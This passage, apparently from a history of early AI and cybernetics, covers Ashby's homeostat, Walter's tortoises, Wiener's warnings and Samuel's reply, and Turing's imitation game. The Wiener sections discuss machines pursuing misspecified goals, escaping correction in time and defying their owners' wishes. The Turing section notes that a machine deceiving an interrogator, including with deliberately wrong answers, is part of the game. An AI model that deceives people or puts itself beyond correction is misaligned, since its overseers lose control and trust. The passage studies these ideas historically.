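It consisted of four boxes, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire attached to the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and picked up a voltage that depended on the magnet's position. The box turned this voltage into a current and sent it to the other three boxes, where it pushed their magnets to one side or the other, so all four magnets kept affecting one another. Each box could also feed its current back to itself. Each connection had one setting for the direction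 of the push and another for its strength.

With some settings, the magnets came to rest at the centre and returned there after a push. With others, every movement made the next one bigger, and the magnets swung out to the side. The magnets' positions stood for what Ashby called *essential variables*, the quantities an animal must keep within limits to survive, such as body temperature.

Ashby then let the machine change its own settings. He gave each box a stepping switch with 25 positions, and each position connected a different set of values taken from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the switch began to step through its positions. It stopped when the magnet came back. The four switches had 25⁴ (390,625) possible combinations.

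In one demonstration, Ashby used a single box connected to itself and reversed the connection, which makes *g* negative in the formula above. The magnet moved away from the centre, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to work. He then reversed the connection again. This time three settings failed before the fourth succeeded. The original setting should have worked again, but the homeostat keeps no record of which settings have worked and just tries the next one.

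In another test, Ashby added a complication that he had thought of only after building the machine. He joined two of the magnets with a thin glass fibre so that they had to move together. The magnets became unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a setting that steadied them. When Ashby gently lifted the fibre away, the magnets became unstable again, because the new setting worked only with the fibre in place.

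Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected backwards to the wing flaps. When the plane tilts, the automatic pilot tilts it farther, and keeps doing so until the plane crashes. A homeostat would make the same mistake at first, but once the tilt became large enough it would start trying other connections, though Ashby didn't discuss how many wrong ones a plane could survive.

In Time's *The Thinking Machine*, Ashby called the homeostat "comfortable" when its magnets were centred, and maintained that its ability to adjust to so many circumstances amounted to thinking. The magazine objected that a seesaw, a compass needle and a sunflower adjust themselves too. Ashby was at least partly right, because a compass needle has only one way of returning to its position, while the homeostat replaces a way that fails. But it does this by trying settings in a fixed order until one works,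 which is a very limited kind of thinking.

Ashby also claimed that living things learn by the same method. He cited an experiment in which a rat on an electrified floor jumps, squeals and bites the bars until it happens to press a pedal that stops the shocks. On the first trial, the rat behaves much like the homeostat. But after about ten trials it usually goes straight to the pedal, and the homeostat has nothing like this memory.

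Random search also becomes impractical in larger machines. Suppose several parts must all have the right setting at once, and each has an even chance of getting it on each try. Four parts need 16 tries on average, and twenty parts need more than a million. An animal's brain must have some way of solving problems piece by piece, or of keeping partial successes.

Turing was interested in Ashby's project before the homeostat existed. In a letter to Ashby of about 19 November 1946, quoted in Gonçalves's *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), he described the brain as "changing its neuron circuits by the growth of axons and dendrites". He advised Ashby to try out his ideas on the electronic computer Turing was then designing instead of building a special machine. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, credits the homeostat with a model of goal-directed search that has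 become central in artificial intelligence.

Ashby chose the homeostat's goal when he set the relays to close at about 45 degrees. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, an observer may interpret the essential values as the machine's goal or ideal. The stepping switches change how the homeostat reaches this goal but cannot move the limits, though a person can. Ashby suggested putting a homeostat on wheels and setting its limits so that it would seek bright light. Simulations in Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (2015) show that a homeostat can control a robot in this way.

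If the switches could also move the limits, the homeostat might acquire a different goal, but probably a useless one. Limits wide enough to permit any swing would end the search at once without steadying the magnets. An animal dies if its temperature rises too far, whatever its brain treats as acceptable. But nothing happens to a homeostat whose magnets swing past their limits, so its variables are essential only because Ashby called them essential.

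Ashby left the choice of means almost entirely to chance. The homeostat keeps the first setting that holds the magnets near the centre, whatever else that setting does. For this reason, it could adapt to a glass fibre that Ashby hadn't planned for, but it also came to depend on the fibre.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, took the opposite approach. He fixed all the connections in advance and asked how much lifelike behaviour he could get from very few parts. He built his first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, in 1948 and 1949.

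Each was a three-wheeled cart under a shell. One motor drove the front wheel and another steered it, always turning it in the same direction. There were two sensors. A photocell turned with the front wheel, so it always faced the way the wheel was pointing, and a switch closed when the shell bumped into something. Between the sensors and the motors Walter put just two vacuum tubes, which he compared to two nerve cells, and a few relays. The circuit had four modes:

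| What the sensors detect | Driving motor | Steering motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no light | Half speed | Full speed | The tortoise wanders in loops and scans the room |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | It heads towards the light |
| Very bright light | Full speed | Half speed | It veers away |
| A bump | Alternates between half and full | Alternates between full and half | It pushes and turns until it is free |

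A tortoise that detects a distant lamp drives towards it, correcting its course whenever the lamp goes out of view. When it gets close, the light becomes too bright and it turns aside. It then circles at a distance, much as Speedy circled the pool. It doesn't get stuck between two equal lamps, because its photocell detects one of them first. It drives to that lamp, turns away and goes to the other.

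Walter had also fitted each tortoise with a small front lamp that was on whenever the steering motor was running. In front of a mirror, the tortoise detected the lamp's reflection and stopped steering, which turned the lamp off. With no light visible, the steering motor restarted and the lamp came back on. The tortoise stayed there flickering and jigging, in Walter's words, "like a clumsy Narcissus". He wrote in *Scientific American* in 1950 that an observer who saw an animal do this might accept it as evidence of some self-awareness.

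Walter chose his words carefully, and the example is more useful as a warning about behavioural evidence. Anyone who has seen the circuit knows that the tortoise can't distinguish its own lamp from any other light. Someone who followed Rosenblueth and Wiener's rule and looked only at the behaviour could easily believe that the tortoise recognised itself.

The tortoises could also return to a hutch to recharge. The hutch had a bright lamp inside, which repelled a tortoise with a full battery. As the battery ran down, the photocell's amplifier became less sensitive, so the bright lamp attracted the tortoise as a dimmer light normally would. The tortoise drove into the hutch and touched the charging contacts, and the charging current switched off its motors. Once the battery was full, the motors started again and the lamp repelled the tortoise from the hutch.

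No part of the tortoise's circuit represents a charger or searches for one, although anyone watching would say that the tortoise goes home when it is hungry, and would have good grounds by the 1943 definition. The tortoise moves according to the light on its photocell, and this leads to the charger only because Walter put the lamp there. If he had moved the lamp to the other end of the room, a tortoise with a low battery would have driven to the lamp and stopped there when its battery ran out. Recharging was Walter's goal, and achieving it depended on the arrangement of the room as well as on the machine.

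Walter argued that the brain's complexity may depend less on how many cells it has than on how richly they are connected. The tortoises are only modest evidence for this. They show that two elements can produce several kinds of behaviour, but onlookers read much of the apparent variety into them, as with the mirror. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had already used a mechanical tortoise in a thought experiment about what machines lack.

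A tortoise's response to a lamp depends on its battery, but it can't learn to seek anything other than moderate light. In 1951 Walter described a learning circuit he had added to the design. If he repeatedly blew a whistle while showing the machine a light, the whistle alone would eventually make it move as though it had seen the light. If he paired the whistle with a bump instead, the machine learned to back up and turn when it heard the sound. The machine could now learn new signals, but Walter still decided which movements they could trigger and, by choosing what to pair with the whistle, whether it signalled something to approach or to avoid.

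## What did Norbert Wiener warn about?

Norbert Wiener, who had helped to define purpose in machines in 1943, worried about machines that nobody could stop in time. In his most quoted sentence on the subject, he urged people to make sure that the aim they give a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". He published it four years after the Dartmouth workshop in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which he adapted from a lecture he had given in Chicago on 27 December 1959.

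Much of the thinking behind that sentence appears earlier, in *Cybernetics* (1948), in a newspaper article that Wiener drafted in 1949 but never published, and in his popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He warned that machines might put huge numbers of people out of work, that a few people might use them to rule everybody else, and that a machine might do what people told it to do instead of what they wanted. The first two warnings are in *Cybernetics*, and he had added the third by 1949.

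### Factories without workers

In a passage of *Cybernetics* available as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener described the computer as an ideal central nervous system for automatic machinery. Photoelectric cells and thermometers would serve as its sense organs, motors would carry out its decisions, and gauges would report what the motors had actually done, providing negative feedback on the scale of a whole factory. Wiener expected computers to undercut people who make routine decisions, just as a steam shovel digs more cheaply than any labourer who has to live on his wages.

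In 1949 a large corporation asked Wiener whether it should develop such equipment. He refused to advise it, and on 13 August he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the American car workers' union. The letter appears online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*. Wiener told Reuther that he would have recommended a small, cheap, fast computer that could run a car assembly line without employees. He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years. If a war took workers into the armed forces and industry had to replace them quickly, mass unemployment might follow within two years.

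Wiener realised that his refusal would not prevent any of this, because other engineers would soon have the same ideas. Butler had seen the same difficulty, that anyone who gives up a machine alone leaves it to competitors. Wiener therefore suggested that the union could make the machines itself and keep the profits for the benefit of labour. If Reuther preferred to suppress the ideas, Wiener would support that too, and he wanted no payment in either case. Union ownership would at least have changed who gained from the machines. Suppression had little chance of working, since Wiener told Reuther that the ideas were "very much in the air".

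Reuther's later policies were more modest. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), he bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace workers with machines. As factory jobs disappeared, he also called for federal job training and aid to distressed communities.

Wiener expected automatic factories to arrive sooner than they did. In a newspaper report of August 1950, reproduced by Afflictor, he warned that the Soviet Union and the new machines together might bring the United States a "decade or more of ruin and despair". Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who became Wiener's main critic, later explained the delay in comments on one of Wiener's papers. Samuel (1981) wrote that most people in the early 1950s underestimated how hard it was to connect a computer to the physical world, because even menial factory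 jobs depend on vision. Computers had taken over much of the work of handling information, which Wiener had expected to remain beyond them. Samuel still thought Wiener was right about how automatic factories would affect society.

### Machines in the hands of a few

Wiener had already refused to help the military. A researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company had asked him for a copy of one of his wartime papers, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published Wiener's reply as an open letter in January 1947. He wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki nobody could assume that giving out scientific information was innocent, and that guided missiles would kill foreign civilians indiscriminately without protecting American ones. He added that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted with it.

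Wiener admitted that the researcher could get the paper elsewhere, so the refusal was mainly a protest. He also said he did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Steve Heims, who introduced a 1989 reissue of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, reports that Wiener avoided money from government agencies and corporations that might compromise his independence. He stayed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, though it worked closely with the military. Most of his scientific colleagues considered him an eccentric.

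Wiener expressed the same distrust of powerful people in *Cybernetics*. Some of his colleagues hoped the new science would improve people's understanding of society enough to outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power. Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

A French Dominican friar, Dominique Dubarle, took the idea much further when he reviewed the book in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints his article. He judged the new computers probably more important than the atomic bomb, and imagined a machine for governing (*machine à gouverner*). Anti-aircraft equipment could already predict where a pilot would probably fly, and engineers could conceive of a machine that chose good chess moves. A machine that collected facts about production, markets and public opinion might predict how a whole population would behave and choose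 the best response. The state would then be the best-informed player in every part of life. It could leave everyone else to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan, without any outside violence.

Dubarle also saw the main obstacle, which was that people react to what happens to them, so the rules of the game keep changing while they play it. His example was the 1948 American presidential election, in which the Gallup poll failed to predict Harry Truman's victory. Predictions would stay reliable only if most people didn't understand what was happening and skilled players exploited this, or if most people willingly left decisions to a few leaders. The machine would therefore work best on a passive population, and Dubarle thought the result might be "a world worse than hell for every clear mind".

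Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, notes that Dubarle wrote this when France had no true computers. Triclot adds that Dubarle missed the idea of the universal machine, which can do the work of any digital computer given the right program and enough storage. Dubarle soon became less alarmed. In September 1950 he wrote that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that people had time to think about it.

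Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He thought Dubarle's machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He was more afraid that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to control everyone else, or that politicians would govern by methods so indifferent to people that a machine might have devised them. In the 1954 edition he added that groups of planners on both sides of the Cold War were already doing something like this by treating world politics as a mathematical game.

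Making machines more faithful to their owners' wishes would not remove this danger, because a governing machine that interpreted those wishes perfectly would be even more dangerous to everyone else.

The 1954 edition is less political than the first. In 1950 Wiener had called the book "a protest against this inhuman use of human beings", and in its last pages he attacked loyalty oaths for teachers and described the FBI as a political censor. The revised edition opens with the physics of probability and lacks that declaration and most of the criticism of America, though it keeps the discussion of Dubarle's machine. Heims connects the changes with the anti-communist atmosphere of 1954, which might have made a publisher nervous, and with Wiener's lack of interest in revising an old book.

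### The monkey's paw and the genie

In 1949 *The New York Times* invited Wiener to write about "the ultimate machine age". An editor asked him to rewrite his first draft, and the newspaper later wanted the first draft back so it could combine the two. Wiener was travelling in Mexico by then and gave up. The second draft stayed in an archive until a researcher found it in December 2012, and the journalist John Markoff published long extracts in the *Times*. A scan of the typescript is available as *The Machine Age*.

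Wiener wrote in the draft that machines "will do what we ask them to do", even when people should have asked for something else. People can ask for the wrong thing because they word a request badly or because they want the wrong thing. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but too little "know-what", meaning an understanding of what their purposes should be. He described an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but cared only about its mechanism, not the music.

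Wiener's favourite illustration of a badly made request was W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A father uses a magic paw to wish for £200. A man from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed the boy and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. The father wishes for his son's return, but when a ghost knocks at the door he uses his last wish to send it away. His first wish got him exactly the sum he asked for, but it hadn't occurred to him to say that his son should stay alive.

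The story has a weakness as evidence about machines, because the paw is meant to hurt people. In Jacobs's version, a holy man put a spell on it to teach people not to interfere with fate. A machine isn't built to teach that lesson, and the easiest way to carry out an order will often be harmless. But Wiener needed only the more limited point that nothing makes a machine avoid a harm its instructions don't mention.

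In his 1960 article, Wiener expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. No one could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. Its makers would have to use war games, with rules for deciding who wins. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and destroy the country in the process.

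Wiener also used the *Arabian Nights* story of a fisherman who opens a sealed bottle and releases a genie that has vowed to kill him. In 1960 he listed it among tales in which magic carries out orders literally, but it doesn't belong there, because the fisherman has given no order and the genie has a plan of its own. Wiener had used the story better in the 1949 draft, where he applied it to machines that learn. He wrote that every degree of independence people give a machine "is a degree of possible defiance of our wishes", and that the genie will not willingly go back into the bottle.

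Wiener drew the same contrast in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He argued that a decision-making machine that can't learn follows its rules completely literally, so people should rely on it only if they have examined those rules and found them acceptable. A machine that can learn may not make the decisions people would have made, or even decisions they would accept. In both cases, the people who hand over a decision remain responsible for it. Wiener was already telling people to check a machine's rules in advance ten years before his famous sentence.

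In the 1954 edition, Wiener suggested a partial remedy for machines that learn. He distinguished a *preference*, a tendency that still leaves other behaviour possible, from a *constraint*, which the designers fix permanently. If they don't build the rules of chess into a learning machine as constraints, it may turn "without notice" into a machine that does something completely different. With the rules fixed, it can still learn better tactics. This works for chess because people can write down all the rules. Writing rules to prevent harm is much harder, and a badly chosen constraint is also permanent, as the inventor of Williamson's humanoids found.

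### The argument of 1960

By 1959 Wiener could point to a real machine that learned, Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM. He explained that a simple game-playing program gives each possible move a score, based on factors such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, and picks the move with the highest score. A learning program also uses the record of past games to adjust how much each factor counts, so that the scoring matches the games that ended in wins. He reported that after ten to twenty hours of playing and training, it could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it.

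His main argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A fast machine can finish a task before people understand how it is doing it.
2. People can't correct a machine in time if they don't know that it needs correcting.
3. Some of its actions can't be undone.
4. The purpose that people put into a machine may differ from the one they have in mind, because they have described it incompletely.
5. So before they start a machine that they can't interrupt in time, they must be sure that its purpose is the right one.

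The second premise explains why an off switch isn't enough. Wiener compared the machine's operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be healthy but who can't stand because they don't receive signals about their body's position. Similarly, people may be able to turn a machine off but not learn in time that they should, even if the machine itself works perfectly. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener remarked that the boy might have drowned if he had needed to search his master's books for the spell to stop it.

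Wiener's other example is a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. It bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The owner needs a warning before the damage is too great. Six months is a long time, so the trouble can't just be that the machine is too quick for a human.

Suppose the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it can sell, and 500,000 unsold bottles would ruin the owner. He has 50 days to notice. If the surplus is 100,000 a day, he has only five. At either speed he would be safe if he counted the stock every morning and could stop production at once.

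People can therefore slow the machine down, check it more often, or limit what it may do without approval, rather than rely only on getting its purpose exactly right. Wiener's sentence allows for this because he applied it only to machines that people can't effectively interrupt. He also had a good reason not to rely on checks, which is that when a machine learns, its designers understand less about how it reaches its conclusions and what its tactics are for. The factory owner knows he should count bottles, but someone supervising a machine that invents its own strategies may not know what to look for.

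Wiener didn't explain how anyone could become "quite sure" of a purpose in advance. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an online essay, points out that he offered no remedy as simple or powerful as his diagnosis. The essay also objects that fables like "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" take the viewpoint of whoever designs the machine and leave out the people who have to live with it. This is a fair criticism of the famous sentence, in which Wiener assumes that "we" share one purpose, but it is less fair to his work as a whole, since he had spent years asking who would own the machines and whom they would be used against.

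Wiener also compared intelligent machines with slaves. Owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Clever Greek slaves, he supposed, must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. This comparison is the weakest part of the article, because a slave has purposes of his own as a person, and Wiener didn't show that a machine would acquire any just by becoming more intelligent. The comparison does support the smaller point that someone who wants a machine to find better methods than his own can't also expect to foresee everything it does.

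### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote. He argued that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, it puts out only what someone has put in. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the passage with cuts, and Pessimists Archive restores the words "Wiener to the contrary" here. According to Samuel, any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who denied this must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion.

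Samuel's claim that nothing comes out unless someone puts it in is true if it means that everything a program does results from its instructions and the data it receives, which Wiener never denied. But if Samuel meant that the programmer knows beforehand what the program will do, his own work shows that he was wrong. He wrote the rules by which his checkers program improved, but he couldn't have known all the moves it would find, or he could have played them himself. Samuel's choice between magic and an illusory will therefore leaves out the most likely possibility, that a program can surprise its programmer while following its instructions.

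Wiener's best examples also don't depend on a machine having a will. The bottle factory ruins its owner by doing what he specified in advance. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" may be even riskier. A machine built to win a war game might calculate that sacrificing a city would gain points, even though its programmers never intended this and would be horrified.

Samuel's reply is more effective against Wiener's comparisons to the genie and the slave. Samuel's program got better at checkers without developing any other goal. Wiener wrote of machines defying people's wishes but didn't explain how they would get a will of their own, and he wasn't consistent about it. In an early 1950s paper that Samuel quoted in 1981, Wiener wrote that the dangers of machines were "not those of an independent will" but came from human stupidity and shortcomings.

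Samuel called that paper level-headed but considered Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid". His view had not changed since *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), where he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981 he still complained that people who shared Wiener's views were blaming the computer for human failings. Wiener also blamed people, but he didn't find this reassuring, because a person who gives a machine the wrong purpose may not discover the mistake until it is too late to stop the machine.

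## What exactly is the imitation game?

Samuel and Wiener disagreed about whether a machine could have a will of its own, but neither suggested an experiment that might settle it. Ten years earlier, Alan Turing had suggested one for a similar dispute about whether machines can think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question with a guessing game. He refused to study how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", because that would leave the answer to an opinion survey such as a Gallup poll, which he called absurd.

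### The rules

In the opening version, an interrogator (C), who can be a man or a woman, questions a man (A) and a woman (B) from a separate room. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and has to work out from their answers which is the man and which is the woman. Ideally the answers arrive by teleprinter, a device that types out messages from another room, so that nobody's voice gives them away.

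The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If the interrogator asks about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is shingled (a short women's style) and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. She can add "I am the woman, don't listen to him!", but this doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing.

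Turing then put a machine in the man's place. He asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before, and offered this question as a substitute for "Can machines think?"

Typed answers hide the players' looks and voices. Turing wanted to separate physical abilities from intellectual ones, and he saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, even if a chemist could make it. He thought penalising a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition would be as unfair as penalising a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. In Čapek's play, Helena Glory mistakes the robot Sulla for a girl because Sulla has a convincing body, which would not help Sulla in Turing's game.

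The questions can still cover almost any subject. In Turing's examples, the player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, and finds a checkmate after fifteen seconds. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, it waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. In *How Did Alan Turing Propose to Test Whether a Computer Can Think?*, Copeland recommends that a machine give late, plausibly wrong answers like this one to pass for a person. The players may also boast of their strength or heroism, since the interrogator sees only what they write and can't demand a demonstration.

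Turing admitted that the game is harder on machines than on people. A man who pretended to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. A machine might think in its own way and lose because it did not sound human. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but said that nobody need worry about it if a machine could play well anyway. Losing the game therefore does not show that a machine can't think, though winning may count in its favour.

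### Why only digital computers may play

Turing found it difficult to define what counts as a machine. He wanted to allow every engineering technique, including experimental ones that produce a working machine its builders can't fully explain, but to exclude people born in the usual way. He considered requiring that all the engineers be of the same sex, but rejected this because biologists might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell. He thought that would be a great achievement, but not what people mean by constructing a thinking machine.

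Turing gave up on allowing every technique for building the machine and admitted only digital computers to the game. This rule excludes Rossum's robots, which a factory makes from living matter.

Turing explained a digital computer by comparing it with a clerk who calculates by following a book of rules. The machine's *store* holds both the numbers and the rules, its *executive unit* carries out single operations such as addition, and its *control* makes sure the machine follows the rules in the right order. Some rules tell the machine to go back to an earlier rule, or to choose its next step according to a number in the store. Turing compared this with a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's every morning until her shoes are ready. She can ask him each day, or she can put up one notice in the hall that also tells him to destroy it when he has the shoes.

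The restriction to digital computers looks severe, but Turing argued that it excludes very little. He considered *discrete-state machines*, which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel with three positions that clicks round once a second unless someone holds it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of the positions. This table describes the wheel completely:

| Position now | Next position, wheel free | Next position, lever holding it | Lamp |
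|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | On |

A digital computer can store the table, keep track of the position and switch a lamp on and off at the right times. Someone who saw only the lamp could not tell whether the wheel or the computer was controlling it. The same method works for any discrete-state machine, if the computer has enough storage and speed. Turing therefore called digital computers *universal machines*. A universal machine needs only a new program to imitate a different machine.

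If any digital computer could play the imitation game well, an ordinary one could too, given enough storage, enough speed and the right program. The question about all possible digital computers therefore reduces to a question about one of them. By Turing's count, the computer at Manchester University, where he worked, could store about 165,000 binary digits. He thought a good player would need about 10⁹, roughly 6,000 times as many, or 125 megabytes.

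Universality does not show that the right program exists. Nobody has a table of states for a person, and a brain may not work in definite steps. Turing expected to get round this by approximation. In a letter of about June 1951 to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves prints, he wrote that if people could describe nerve cells as random processes, a large and fast enough computer could calculate samples of their behaviour. He considered the difference between brains and machines "largely a quantitative matter". But he also admitted that people might never have enough storage, or might have enough and still not find the program.

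### From a chess game to a jury

Turing described several imitation games between 1948 and 1952, and the rules changed each time. The earliest is in "Intelligent Machinery", a report he wrote in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory. Proudfoot quotes the passage in full in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. A weak chess player sits in one room and exchanges moves with an opponent in another. The opponent is either a second weak player or a "paper machine", a person who works out each move by following a written program. Turing thought the first player might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he had. He added that he had done such an experiment, though his description was an idealized version of it.

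Turing introduced the chess experiment to illustrate his remark that whether people regard something as intelligent depends on their own state of mind and training as well as on the thing itself. One man might call a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, would not. Proudfoot takes this to be the idea behind all the later games, and it explains why Turing always included someone who didn't know how the hidden player worked.

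Turing's 1950 paper describes more than one version of the game. He first introduced a man and a woman as players, then put a machine in the man's place without mentioning any change to the woman's part. A few pages later, when he restated the question in terms of a single computer, he gave the woman's part to a man. He also imagined a computer playing against the machine it was imitating. He compared a version without player B (originally the woman) to an oral examination that tests whether a student understands something or has only memorized it.

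In January 1952 Turing described another version on BBC radio, in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952). Here a jury replaces the single interrogator and questions one hidden player at a time. The jurors should not be experts on machines, but they may ask anything. The machine may use "all sorts of tricks" to seem human.

| Version | Hidden players | Judge | Standard of success |
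|---|---|---|---|
| 1948, chess | A weak player or a paper machine | Another weak player | The judge finds it hard to tell which |
| 1950, opening game | A man and a woman | One interrogator | The interrogator takes the man for the woman |
| 1950, machine in the man's place | A machine and, apparently, a woman | One interrogator | The interrogator is wrong as often as in the opening game |
| 1950, machine against machine | A computer and the machine it imitates | One interrogator | The interrogator can't tell them apart |
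| 1950, after the argument from universality | A computer and a man | One interrogator | The computer plays "satisfactorily" |
| 1952, radio | A machine or a man | A jury | The machine takes in a "considerable proportion" of the jury |

Turing noticed a problem with judging one player at a time. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, jurors who are afraid of looking foolish might call every player a machine without thinking. Turing's rule that the jury must sometimes meet a real man helps to expose this. If half the players are men, a jury that always answers "machine" will misjudge every man and so be wrong half the time. In the three-player game, an interrogator can't do this because he or she must choose one of the two players as the genuine one.

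### The Manchester debates of 1949

Chess had been Turing's favourite example of machine intelligence since at least February 1946. In the 1948 report he wrote that learning languages would be more impressive, because it is the most human of the activities he was considering, but that it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement. Two years later he chose conversation, a change Gonçalves attributes to Turing's arguments in 1949 with his Manchester colleagues Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, and Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher.

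On 9 June 1949 Jefferson gave a lecture in London called "The Mind of Mechanical Man". Its best-known argument was that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of emotions it felt. Turing told *The Times* that this was perhaps a little unfair, since another machine would be a better judge of a machine's sonnet. Jefferson also treated speech as the great difference between people and animals. He cited the French philosopher René Descartes, who had observed that a parrot repeats only what someone has taught it and never uses words to express its own thoughts. Turing later read the printed lecture and marked this passage in pencil.

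In the same lecture, Jefferson imagined a mechanical tortoise, like Grey Walter's, that avoided bright lights and cold and seemed to be frightened by loud noises. He thought a good demonstrator might persuade credulous people that it was real, but that another tortoise would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". He believed that sex hormones produce peculiarities of behaviour that a machine without hormones could not show.

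Gonçalves suggests that Turing based his game partly on this passage. Turing put the imitation next to a genuine example, as Jefferson had, and chose a task in which the player must behave like a member of a particular sex. This would explain why the man and the woman appear in the 1950 paper but not in the games of 1948 and 1952.

The comparison isn't exact, however, because Jefferson's real tortoise judges the mechanical one rather than competing with it, so its role is closer to the interrogator's than to the woman's. Gonçalves also cites no statement by Turing that connects the tortoises to the game. But Turing had read the lecture closely and answered other parts of it in his paper, so the lecture probably influenced him.

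Polanyi raised his objections on 27 October 1949, at a seminar that the philosopher Dorothy Emmet organised at the university. He relied on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which says that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Polanyi argued that a person can recognise such truths and a machine cannot. According to the surviving notes, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the mathematician Max Newman replied that a definite rule produces these extra statements, so a machine can produce them too. He thought logic could not settle the question and that people would have to investigate it by experiment.

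Gonçalves reports that Polanyi also dismissed chess as a test of intelligence, because a machine can carry out any activity whose rules people can specify. Nobody can specify the rules of a good conversation in the same way, so Turing's choice of conversation answered both Polanyi's objection and Jefferson's point about speech. It also made the task far harder for the machine.

In *Michael Polanyi*, an edition of the seminar's documents, Blum traces the origin of Turing's paper to the event. The blog post *Manchester minds and MIT ones* concludes that the seminar did not get very far, but that one participant's obtuseness may well have provoked Turing into writing.

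### Forecasts and scores

Turing believed, in the best-known forecast of his 1950 paper, that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The interrogator has only two possible answers, and the wrong one is to take the machine for the human, so Turing was predicting that the machine would win at least 30 per cent of rounds.

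Turing's forecast was well short of equality, because a machine that nobody could tell from its human opponent would win half the rounds. He expected most interrogators to still identify the machine correctly.

The question at the start of the paper sets a different standard, because it compares the machine with the man. If the man deceives the interrogator in, say, 40 per cent of rounds, the machine must do so at least as often. A machine that managed 30 per cent would fulfil the forecast but fall short of the man. All the figures in the table below are invented. The last pair is Sterrett's, from *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test*.

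| Man deceives | Machine deceives | Does the machine reach the 30 per cent in the forecast? | Does it match the man? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | Yes | No |
| 40% | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 25% | No | Yes |
| 1% | 3% | No | Yes |

Sterrett uses her example to show that a machine can do better than a man on this standard, which she considers an advantage. But the example also shows a weakness in the standard, because beating the man means little if interrogators still catch the machine 97 times in 100. The comparison is informative only if the men are reasonably good at deceiving people.

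Men may be very good at deceiving the interrogator. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) had men and women play the opening game, and the men deceived the interrogators in 21 of 37 rounds, or 57 per cent. With so few rounds, the true figure could easily be below half. But if it is near 57 per cent, matching the man is much harder for a machine than reaching 30 per cent.

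Turing didn't say how many rounds to play, but the number matters. Suppose the man wins 40 rounds out of 100 and the machine wins 30 out of 100. If the two were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. It would take hundreds of rounds to tell them apart with any confidence.

On the radio in 1952, Turing sounded much less hopeful. When Newman asked how long it would be before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, Turing answered "at least 100 years". Copeland therefore calls it an urban myth that Turing expected machines to pass his test by 2000. Copeland is right if passing means doing as well as the man, because in 1950 Turing predicted only a 30 per cent chance of fooling the interrogator after five minutes.

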